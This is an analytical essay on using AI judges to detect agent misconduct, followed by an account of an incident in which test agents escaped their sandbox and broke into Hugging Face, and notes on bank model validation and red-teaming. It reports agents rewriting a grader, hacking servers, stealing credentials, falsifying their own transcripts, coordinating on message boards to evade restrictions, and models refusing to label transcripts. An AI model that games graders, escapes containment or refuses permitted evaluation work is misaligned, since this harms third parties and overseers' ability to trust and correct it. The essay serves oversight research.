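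At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every judge caught, OpenAI's o3 model was supposed to build a system for solving programming problems. The model found that it shared some software with the program that graded it, and rewrote the grading function to pass every submission. Hall and Thompson also report trickier cases that the judges missed.

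Reward hacking detection seems to have improved since METR's test, while sandbagging detection has barely changed from 78%. Some sandbagging may leave little trace in the transcript, which would explain why newer models don't detect much more of it. The improvement in reward hacking detection might be slightly overstated, because most of MALT had been public for a year and the newer models could have seen some of it in training.

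Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect the models would have complied with different wording, but kept METR's instructions so that the results would be comparable. In a separate comparison of AI investigators, *How good are slop vestigators*, Fable 5.1 refused every request, and in five of six runs Opus 5 handed over partway to the weaker Opus 4.8. An evaluator who doesn't record such a switch could attribute one model's verdicts to another.

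Hall and Thompson also added a second dataset, containing risky behaviour by agents working for real users. MALT can't cover this because all its transcripts come from tests. An agent with no grader to fool will misbehave in other ways, and a judge's error rates may differ on that behaviour.

They conclude overall that the judges aren't good enough for catching nearly every bad case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. The first claim is easy to demonstrate with arithmetic, but the second holds only under conditions that are harder to meet than they seem.

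### A million transcripts

Suppose a company has a million transcripts from its agents, and 1% of them are bad. Its judge model flags 80% of the bad transcripts and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 49,500 | 57,500 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 940,500 | 942,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 14% of the flagged transcripts are bad. At 20 minutes each, one person working full time would need more than nine years to read all the flagged transcripts, at a cost of about $2.9 million at $150 an hour. Running the judge costs much less. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* puts the cost of a verdict at $0.04 for a cheap judge and $0.42 for an expensive one, or $40,000 to $420,000 for the million transcripts. Very long transcripts would cost more.

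The judge's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half of its flags to be correct at the same detection rate. Raising the cutoff would reduce false alarms, but the judge would then miss more than the current 2,000 bad transcripts. If one of the missed transcripts records an agent breaking into another company's servers, catching the other 8,000 would do little to make up for it.

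A 5% false-alarm rate was a sensible choice for METR because its evaluations are small enough for staff to check the false alarms. The same rate is far too high for finding individual cases of a rare behaviour in a million transcripts.

### Estimating how common the misconduct is

A company that only wants to know the overall rate doesn't need to identify the bad transcripts. If *r* is the true share of bad transcripts, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the judge will flag a share *F* equal to

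*F* = *rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*.

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*F* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

In the example, the judge flags 5.75% of the transcripts. Subtracting the 5% false-positive rate leaves 0.75 points, and dividing that by 75 points (the 80% detection rate minus the 5% false-positive rate) gives 1%, the true rate. The company still doesn't know which flags are false, but it knows roughly how many to expect and can subtract them. Public health researchers use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

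The estimate depends on accurate values for *d* and *f*, and for rare behaviour errors in *f* matter far more. If the company assumed a detection rate of 70% or 90%, its estimate would still be close, at 1.2% or 0.9%. If it assumed a false-positive rate of 4.5%, which is half a point too low, the estimate would rise to 1.7%, and at 5.5% it would fall to 0.3%.

MALT is too small to measure a judge's false-positive rate precisely enough. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of 1,014 harmless transcripts, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.8% to 6.5%. The company's estimate would be 2.6% if the true rate were 3.8%, and negative if it were 6.5%. Measuring the rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 180,000 human-checked harmless transcripts.

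The method works much better for common behaviour. If 20% of transcripts contained misconduct, the same uncertainty about false positives would only move the estimate between about 18% and 21%. The method can also track changes in the rate of misconduct. If the flagged share rises from 5.75% to 6.5%, the rate has risen by about one percentage point whether the false-positive rate is 4.5% or 5.5%. This assumes that the judge's error rates haven't changed, but they may well have if the company has switched to an agent that behaves differently.

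A judge's error rates can also differ between kinds of transcripts. For example, it might recognise test tampering in METR's programming tasks but misread an unusual refund. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a judge's detection and false-positive rates in its estimate, and extends the calculation to judges that are more accurate on some kinds of output than others. According to the paper, most existing methods either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or correct them by rules of thumb.

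*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* estimated how often coding agents misbehave in ordinary use, based on 8,600 transcripts, some of them from a public collection. Using real transcripts avoids the problem of agents recognising a test, but judges can still raise false alarms. At MALT's 5% false-alarm rate, a judge could flag around 430 of those transcripts even if every agent had behaved perfectly.

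### How many human labels a judge can save

A company could have people label a random sample of its own transcripts instead of using error rates from MALT. It could then use the difference between the human verdicts and the judge's to correct the judge's figure for the whole million. If people found 12 bad transcripts in a sample of 1,000 and the judge flagged 60 in the same sample, the judge would have overcounted by 4.8 percentage points. Subtracting that from 5.75% gives a corrected estimate of 0.95%.

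This correction is unbiased, meaning that it doesn't lean too high or too low on average, however poor the judge is. What the company wants to know is whether using the judge let it get away with fewer human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much any such method can save. With a very large number of judge verdicts and the best weighting of the two kinds of evidence, the share of labels saved is

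*ρ*²,

where *ρ* is here the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. A judge with a correlation of 0.7 would save about half the labels, and one with a correlation of 0.3 would save 9%.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, combining its verdicts with human labels can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The proof covers methods that give an unbiased answer from yes-or-no verdicts and human labels for a random sample of cases. A slightly weaker version holds when the judge gives a graded score. The limit applies even when judge verdicts are free and unlimited. In tests on two standard benchmarks, the researchers saw savings of more than half only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

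The limit applies to the models that evaluators most want to test, since a new model is likely to be better than the available judges in at least some respects. A judge that can't answer a question correctly may mark a correct answer wrong. Suppose a judge can answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions and is always wrong on the rest, where it approves wrong answers and rejects right ones. One new model gets all of the 80% right plus half of the rest, for a true score of 90%. A second gets the same 80% right plus three quarters of the rest, for 95%. The judge gives the first model 90% and the second 85%, so it ranks the better model lower.

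An AI judge can agree with people most of the time and still rank models incorrectly. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the true verdict in 85% of cases could overrate one model by 15 percentage points and underrate another by 15. Such a judge is certain to rank two models correctly only if they differ by more than 30 points, and leading models often differ by two or three.

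A judge can notice that an agent has tampered with a clock even if it couldn't write faster code itself, so it may be more accurate than the comparison with a new model's abilities would suggest. But it still saves few labels when misconduct is rare. In the example with a million transcripts, where 1% are bad, the judge's correlation with the truth is only about 0.32, and it saves about 10% of the labels. It classifies about 95% of the transcripts correctly, but calling every transcript harmless would be correct 99% of the time. If 20% of the transcripts were bad, the same judge would save about 56% of the labels.

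When bad transcripts are rare, the company can make better use of the judge by reading a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones, then weighting the results by the true sizes of the two groups. Dorner and colleagues assume instead that people label a random sample. Estimating the 1% rate to within about 0.2 percentage points takes roughly 10,000 random labels. Using the judge to correct a random sample would reduce that to about 9,000. Reading about 1,270 flagged transcripts and 2,770 unflagged ones would give the same precision with about 4,000 labels. Most of the reading would still be of unflagged transcripts, because any bad transcripts the judge missed are among them.

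### Judges that favour similar models

Choosing a judge from a different developer is a common precaution against favouritism. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) gives reasons to doubt that this is enough. Nine judge models marked 39 models' written answers to several thousand difficult questions, without an answer key. The researchers measured the 39 models' real accuracy by having them answer the same questions in multiple-choice form.

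To measure how alike two models are, Goel and colleagues compared their mistakes. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure, like Krippendorff's alpha, allows for chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In the simplest version, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions if their mistakes were unrelated. If they agree on 91%, then *κ* is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was.

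All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One large Qwen model estimated that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time, but on the multiple-choice questions the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Accuracy accounts for part of the pattern, because a capable judge resembles other capable models. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

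The favouritism extended to similar models from other developers, so using a judge from a different developer is only a rough safeguard. The study measured a correlation and couldn't show that similarity caused the higher marks. The judges were also marking factual answers without a key, and a judge that shares a model's misconception will approve it. It is less clear whether judges show the same favouritism when they read transcripts for misconduct.

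MALT isn't well suited to testing whether AI judges favour models from their own company. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced all the prompted sandbagging, so a judge that was lenient towards Claude models would look much like one that was bad at detecting sandbagging. METR's Claude judges did poorly, but METR's explanation is that the instructions didn't suit them, which fits the result as well as favouritism does. Telling the judges which model they were reading made no difference to how well they caught sandbagging. This is evidence against favouritism based on a model's name, though a judge could still favour a familiar way of reasoning without knowing which model produced it. Hall and Thompson say they are starting to study favouritism between models from the same company.

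Goel and colleagues also compared the mistakes of 130 models, grouped by ability. The more capable the models, the more their mistakes overlapped, even when the models came from different developers. These are all older models, and the trend might not have continued. If it has, replacing an old judge with a better one would lead to fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones would be more likely to match those of the model under test.

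### What a panel adds

If three judges each misjudge about 20% of transcripts, their majority vote will be wrong on about 10% when their errors are independent, and on about 20% when they all misjudge the same transcripts.

Real panels fall between those two cases. The nine judges with roughly two independent votes come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which tested them on short language puzzles, each labelled by 100 people. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single member. More sophisticated weighting of the votes didn't fix this, because no weighting can recover information the judges collectively lack.

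In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping products, a panel of 21 judges, each a combination of a model and instructions, did better than any single member, even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Adding a new model family therefore helped more than adding new instructions for a model already on the panel.

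For the same reason, a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it seems. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten judges with publicly available weights and found that, even when all ten agreed, they provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Two further judges, identical except for the random starting point of their training, had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore reduced the correlation by only about a third.

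Counting every vote as a separate observation can also make a weak result look statistically significant. Ten judges who each compare the same 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes but still cover only 100 pairs. Petri's 2025 pilot produced nearly 39,000 sets of scores from 7,770 transcripts, so a confidence interval based on the larger number would have been too narrow.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, recommends a panel of three judges from different developers for the best coverage, at $0.89 a transcript. It based this advice on comparing judges with a reference produced by other models, and it warns readers not to treat that reference as ground truth.

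A company with a million transcripts might use a second judge to check the 57,500 flags and keep only those that both judges support. If the second judge had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first judge's, about 8,900 flags would remain, and 72% of them would be real. If the errors had a correlation of 0.34, as *SynthAVE* found between model families, about 25,400 would remain and 27% would be real. This second estimate is only a guide, because errors on agent transcripts may overlap more or less than errors on shopping labels. Even with that correlation, the second judge would more than halve the number of transcripts to read, but it would also drop about 1,100 of the 8,000 bad transcripts that the first judge had caught.

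## The Hugging Face breach and the AI agents that investigated it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside investigators then had to work out what more than a thousand agents had done, and why. They could read only a small fraction of the records themselves, so they gave most of the reading to other AI agents. The investigators had no planted faults or existing human labels to check the results against, so the case shows how far people can check AI analysts when nobody knows the answer in advance.

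### What the agents reached

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to use a particular vulnerability to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Many of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that the intended vulnerability doesn't work on 30% to 40% of the target programs.

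OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. From 8 July, about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do.

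The agents had worked out their flags within hours and didn't need Hugging Face to get them. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they expected an AI judge to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such judge, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags. The prospect of an AI judge, which testers might hope would discourage cheating, led to more elaborate cheating in this case.

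OpenAI said the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, obtained some private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also took over a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider. Wijk and colleagues reported that Modal's own infrastructure stayed intact. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the models had broken into four accounts on four public services, which the company didn't name.

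Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, where they eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to find the cause, and it disclosed its involvement on 21 July. The company says the events didn't affect its customers' data.

OpenAI quarantined the research model and delayed its frontier training runs. It also promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for monitoring models' written reasoning. Some of these measures could have come sooner, because an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant those observations were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging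 Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

### A failed sandbox and an open one

OpenAI turns off internet access for only some tasks. If an agent misuses access that its testers gave it, the sandbox has worked as designed and the testers have accepted that risk. The ExploitGym agents weren't supposed to have internet access, so the sandbox itself failed when they got it in July.

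The safety of a test with internet access depends on how the target model behaves, which is often what the testers want to measure. They can restrict which sites the model may reach and watch what it does there, but they can't promise outsiders that the test is harmless. A sealed sandbox is supposed to be safe however badly the model behaves. After July, that claim needs a qualification, because the sandbox's safety depends on how good the model is at finding weaknesses. A sandbox that held last year's models may not hold the next ones. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three investigators, makes this argument in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. She calls securing test environments alone a "losing battle" and would rather have models that aren't motivated to cheat.

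Audits with simulated tools, such as an ordinary Petri run, avoid much of this danger, but the simulation is too crude for a serious hacking test. Tests of the most dangerous skills therefore most need real code, and testers often run them with fewer safeguards.

Failures also add to the cost of sandbox tests. The outside investigation used about $400,000 worth of model time, as much as 800 full Petri audits at the earlier estimate of $500 each. That figure excludes OpenAI's own investigation, the delayed training runs and Hugging Face's repairs. The average cost per test may still be low if such failures are rare enough, but Hugging Face bore part of the cost of this failure even though it wasn't running the test.

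### Six days at OpenAI

Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the models had, how they reasoned and collaborated, and whether they tried to conceal what they did. The plan was for a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, each time after they had reported gaps in the data.

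| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message board entries | Tokens allowed per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | about 80, later about 280 | about 150,000, later 1.2 million | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. Put together, they came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. The transcripts were a bigger problem because many were millions of tokens long. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares their total length to 10,000 novels. At 90,000 words a novel and 250 words a minute, reading them once would take 60,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for three people.

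The investigators therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large teams of further agents. They ran 12 sweeps. In each one, the model read every section of every transcript, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as joining the attack, deceiving people or tampering with records, and rated what it found from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated findings and a random selection of the rest, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote reports. The investigators themselves read many of the message board's posts, along with transcript excerpts that an agent had usually picked out.

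The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and buried the important findings. The investigators didn't have time to take in much of the material from the sweeps on large joint projects and team structures.

### What the AI analysts got wrong

Wijk and colleagues list the agents' mistakes that they know of, some of which were quite basic. One agent preparing a chart left out a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, told to look for anything interesting, made many claims that didn't hold up, though it also found some real conflicts between agents.

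The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote up the case never clearly said that the change was malicious and its description deceptive. A second analyst, asked by the investigators to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers had approved the job.

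A sympathetic summary can mislead even when it gets every event right, and the reader has to go back to the original to see how. This makes the error harder to catch than transcripts missing from a chart, which a person will notice by counting the transcripts again. The error also skews the same way each time, so collecting more summaries from the same model won't cancel it out.

An early sweep for deception also missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A later sweep for tampering, with follow-up work, found at least 96 falsified transcripts, about 7% of the total. That figure is probably too low, because the later sweep missed cases that the investigators knew about from elsewhere. The estimated share of agents that showed an interest in tampering depended heavily on the definition. It was 20% or more in the final sweep and around 50% in earlier estimates, which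 used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of interfering with the scoring.

The investigators reduced some of these problems by changing their instructions to the analysts, but they still believe that a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. The AI judges that caught most of the reward hacking in METR's labelled transcripts had an easier task, because they had to answer only one question about each transcript. Nobody has measured how often such models make mistakes when they must reconstruct what a thousand agents did.

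### An analyst that had taken part

GPT-5.6 Sol was the main analyst of the attack and had also played a minor part in it. During the incident, its agents had cooperated with others in activity they recognised as outside their task. Wijk and colleagues worried that reading about this collusion might make the analysts more inclined to collude. They noticed no case of an analyst lying, but they aren't confident they would have detected one. Cotra told Axios that the team doesn't believe the model deceived them but can't confirm this.

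Catching a false summary requires comparing it with the original transcript, and the investigators had turned to AI because they couldn't read the originals. They spot-checked the analysts' work, but the excerpts were hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. The case of the malicious code change showed that a second opinion from another copy of GPT-5.6 was of limited value.

A model from another developer would have been a partial safeguard. The analyst models that Wijk and colleagues name, GPT-5.6 Sol and the related GPT-5.6 Terra, are both from OpenAI. Using a competitor's service would probably have meant sending it OpenAI's unpublished transcripts, which OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted. An open model running on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that, but it would have been less capable.

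The investigators also couldn't question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. For the same reason, they couldn't rerun the test under different conditions, such as giving the model only solvable tasks to see whether it still looked for ways to cheat.

Some of the evidence was unreliable because agents had falsified parts of it. All the falsifications that the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. More ambitious tampering might leave no trace in a transcript, but Wijk and colleagues argue that if it had occurred, they would expect to see some moderately skilled attempts as well, and they saw none. This argument is sensible, but it assumes that the same analysts would have found such attempts.

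### What the investigators could check

The most useful check was to pick messages at random from the board and look for the agents that wrote them. If the transcripts were complete, they would include the writer of every message. On the second visit, the investigators sampled 100 messages, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could find the writers of only three of those 15. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six, and a larger sample suggested that the 285 transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI then provided the much bigger set. Without this check, the report might have described a selected minority of the agents as typical.

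The investigators repeated the test on the final set with 100 new messages. They matched 93 to the exact action that wrote them and another six to an agent or its script, but found no source for the remaining one. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. That is slightly too confident on this evidence alone, because 99 out of 100 is also compatible with a true share just under 95%. They estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity, since many transcripts are missing short stretches.

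An AI analyst also did this tracing, but its answer was the location of a message in a transcript, which a person can look up in a few minutes. A claim about why an agent joined the attack takes far longer to verify.

The investigators tested the timeline in a similar way. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see the time. They sent OpenAI 20 actions and asked for the exact times. Their dates and times were right to within seconds for the ten actions where an agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten in between. They also ran about 139,000 tests in which they hid a known time and had the method estimate it. The median error was 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours. The 20 exact times came from OpenAI, the company under investigation, so they help check the AI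 analysts' work but not OpenAI.

These checks support the basic account of who did what and when. The count of 700 attackers comes from a sweep by GPT-5.6 Sol, but an approximate figure is enough. If the model had wrongly flagged 5% of the uninvolved agents, the count would be about 30 too high.

The findings about what the agents did *not* do are less reliable. Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the work, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This finding depends on a model recognising deception, and that model had missed falsified transcripts in one sweep and played down a deceptive code change in another report. The finding may still be true, and many agents wrote openly that they wanted to fool the automated scorer.

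### Faster and less certain

Wijk and colleagues say a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the same time without AI. They also say they are less confident in their conclusions than they would be about a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

Both judgements are fair. At $150 an hour, 60,000 hours of human reading would cost $9 million, more than 20 times what the investigators spent on model time. No company or nonprofit is likely to pay that after each incident, and the results would arrive years too late.

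However, the first judgement depends on the words "in the same time", and six days was a choice. In three months, the same three people could have read about 1,500 hours' worth of text, or 2.5% of the total. If they had used that time to read some 33 randomly chosen transcripts in full, they could have compared their verdicts with the analysts' and got at least a rough error rate for common behaviour. They would still have needed AI to find the rare events.

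Albergotti draws a harsher conclusion. People often answer warnings about rogue AI by saying that humanity will have plenty of AI on its own side, and he thinks this idea "came up short" in a real-world test. He wants much more investment in tools for monitoring AI, perhaps with government support. He is right that the AI analysts were unreliable, but the investigators would have learned far less without them. The case supports giving investigators more people and time at least as strongly as it supports investing in monitoring tools.

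### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of their data came from the last week of that period. They were not allowed to examine the earlier activity in training, the later break-in on OpenAI's own network, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. The day before the agreement, METR had published an outline of what an outside investigation of this kind should cover. The agreement left out three topics from that outline: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

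OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the models' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. The investigators state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They took no payment, but OpenAI provided the $400,000 in credits. It also commented on drafts, which led them to change the emphasis and tone in places.

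Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee and now chief scientist at the policy research nonprofit AI Now Institute, argues that trade secrets don't justify limits like these. She points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though those industries also care about their intellectual property.

The investigators say they got a great deal of access. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, let them talk to nine researchers in some depth, and invited them back when the data proved incomplete. They call this an excellent precedent. They also acknowledge a conflict of interest, because METR needs good relations with AI companies and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators at all. They say this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

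Their openness about this makes the report more credible than if they had claimed full independence, but it doesn't make up for the questions they weren't allowed to ask. On 4 September, nine days after the report came out, Reuters revealed that another group of OpenAI agents had used a German-language wiki for programmers as a message board in May. The Next Web describes more than 15,000 edits in which the agents shared ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. Two outside researchers had found the edits in late August by searching the open web. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story, although its officials had known for weeks.

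The wiki is directly relevant to whether the July behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Investigating that question was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' work, but they mentioned in a footnote that, according to OpenAI researchers, the models had been improvising message boards since at least May, and that other companies' agents had done so too.

Outsiders have since taken a longer look at one of the excluded subjects, OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. METR says that in October one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system and found several new weaknesses. Cotra wants rules that apply to every company, so that safety depends less on what each one chooses to do. California and Illinois have begun to legislate on who may audit AI.

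## What AI agents add to model validation in banks and to red-teaming teams

The investigators of the Hugging Face breach compared using AI agents with reading everything by hand, which would have taken years. In routine professional work, the same comparison can give agents too much credit, because ordinary software might have saved much of that time. Banks are a good place to see what agents add, since they were checking models long before they had AI agents.

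### How banks check their models

Banks use statistical models for tasks such as estimating how likely a borrower is to default. Developers build and test each model, then a separate validation team looks for mistakes by comparing the code with the specification, trying unusual inputs and checking predictions against what happened. Internal audit assesses whether the validators' work is rigorous, generally without repeating it.

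In April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing model risk. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validation covers the soundness of a model's design, its results in practice and its performance as conditions change. The regulators also expect "effective challenge" from people who know enough to criticise a model, are independent enough to do so objectively, and have enough standing to get it changed. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

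The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. If an AI agent helps validate a credit model, the guidance applies to the credit model but not to the agent, and the bank has to decide how to control the agent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that sets no new requirements for banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

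### Savings that need no agent

Before an agent can help with validation, a bank usually has to digitise its records, sort out which version of each document is current, and write standard tests. All of this saves time even if the agent never runs. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, proposes measuring the two kinds of saving by comparing three ways of working:

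- **Manual practice:** the bank validates models as it does now.
- **Scripted workflow:** software keeps versioned records and runs mandatory tests in a fixed order, without a language model, and people approve the results.
- **Scripted workflow with an agent:** everything stays the same, except that an agent takes on one task.

The improvement from manual practice to the scripted workflow comes from automation. The agent's contribution is only what it adds to the scripted workflow.

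Nobody has run an AI agent through this comparison yet. Ahmadi Achachlouei tested only the scoring method, on an invented credit scorecard, so the study has no figures for the time or money an agent would save. The scorecard estimates a customer's chance of default from the share of their credit limit they use. A score of 600 means the odds are 50 to 1 that the customer won't default, and each doubling of those odds adds 20 points. The bank approves customers who score at least 550.

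Like AuditBench, the study uses planted faults, five in all, spread over four versions of the scorecard. Two other versions have no faults, though one contains harmless changes that a careless validator might report as faults.

| Planted fault | Found by scripts alone |
|---|---|
| Wrong weight for customers near their credit limit | Yes |
| Customers at exactly 80% of their limit put in the wrong group | Yes |
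| No test of that boundary in the test plan | Yes |
| Developers call the predictions acceptable, but one group had 45 defaults where the model expected 20 | No |
| A study of using applicants' district lacks evidence of how this would affect different groups | No |

The wrong weight affects an individual customer more than the boundary fault does. Someone using 90% of their limit should have about a 16% chance of default and a score of 536, and the bank should refuse them. The faulty version calculates a chance of about 7% and a score of 561, so the bank approves them. The boundary fault raises a score by 11.5 points without changing the decision, so a test that compared only decisions would miss it. The scripts caught both faults because they ran 40 chosen inputs, including values at and just beside each boundary, and compared the full results.

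Finding the mismatch in defaults didn't require an agent either. After Ahmadi Achachlouei added a script that compares predicted and actual defaults for each group, the scripts found four of the five faults. Only the gap in the district study still seemed to require a person or an agent to notice that relevant evidence was missing.

### Giving an agent the right credit

To test the scoring, Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote five simple programs that imitate ways an agent might behave. The ideal program has the right answers built in, so its score doesn't measure what a real agent could do. The results below are from before the extra script.

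| Imitated behaviour | All faults found | Faults found beyond the scripts | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the ideal answers | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Repeats what the scripts found | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | None |
| Asks for more evidence everywhere | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary requests |
| Reports harmless differences | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 false alarms on 14 harmless items |
| Believes the developers | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Accepts all 3 false claims |

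A bank that looked only at the total would think all four flawed programs had found most of the faults. Adding the extra script raised the total for the program that repeats the scripts' findings from three to four, although the program hadn't changed.

Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes turning an agent's finding into a script whenever a script could catch the same fault. The agent gets credit for the discovery once, and the next round compares the agent with the improved scripts. A useful agent could therefore appear to contribute less each year, even while the scripts based on its findings keep saving time. Crediting its discoveries is meant to record that contribution.

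### What the agent would have to save

An agent pays for itself only if it saves enough staff time after people have checked and corrected its work. If *C* is the extra fixed cost, *N* the number of validations it covers, *c* the extra running cost of each and *r* the hourly cost of staff, the saving per validation must exceed

*h* = (*C*/*N* + *c*) / *r*.

If the agent has a fixed cost of $100,000 and a running cost of $100 per validation, and staff cost $150 an hour, it has to save more than 67 hours per validation if the bank does 10 of them, 34 hours if it does 20, and 14 hours if it does 50. These inputs are illustrative. The running cost accounts for only 40 minutes of each figure, so using the agent on more validations would reduce the hours it has to save far more than switching to a cheaper model would.

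The proposed controls would let an agent read records and suggest findings, but not skip a test, decide how serious a fault is or approve a model. The agent would treat the developers' documents as evidence, not instructions, because a document could contain text written to manipulate the agent. Each run would stop after five minutes, 16 tool calls or $5 of model use. The demonstration software includes many of the checks on records and answers, but it does not enforce the agent's limits.

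The study tests a measuring method on six versions of one scorecard. Its author wrote the faults, the imitation agents and the scoring rules, so it is unsurprising that the method could tell them apart. Earlier versions of the software passed all their own checks despite containing nine serious defects. Because of one defect, the comparison never ran the model it was supposed to test, so every model passed. AI-assisted reviews led by the author found the nine defects. This is the closest the study comes to evidence that AI helps with validation, but there was no review without AI for comparison.

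### Red-teaming with four agents

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tested working agents. They studied *red-teaming*, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its faults, using an AI shopping assistant as the target. After 15 meetings with three practitioners from online retail, they divided the work between people and four agents.

| Task | Agent's part | Person's part |
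|---|---|---|
| Think of attacks | Suggests three at a time | Chooses, edits or writes their own |
| Read the assistant's replies | None | Decides whether to continue |
| Identify failures | Flags them and rates the risk | Confirms or dismisses them |
| Write the report | Drafts it | Edits and submits it |
| Group findings from many audits | Does all of it | None |
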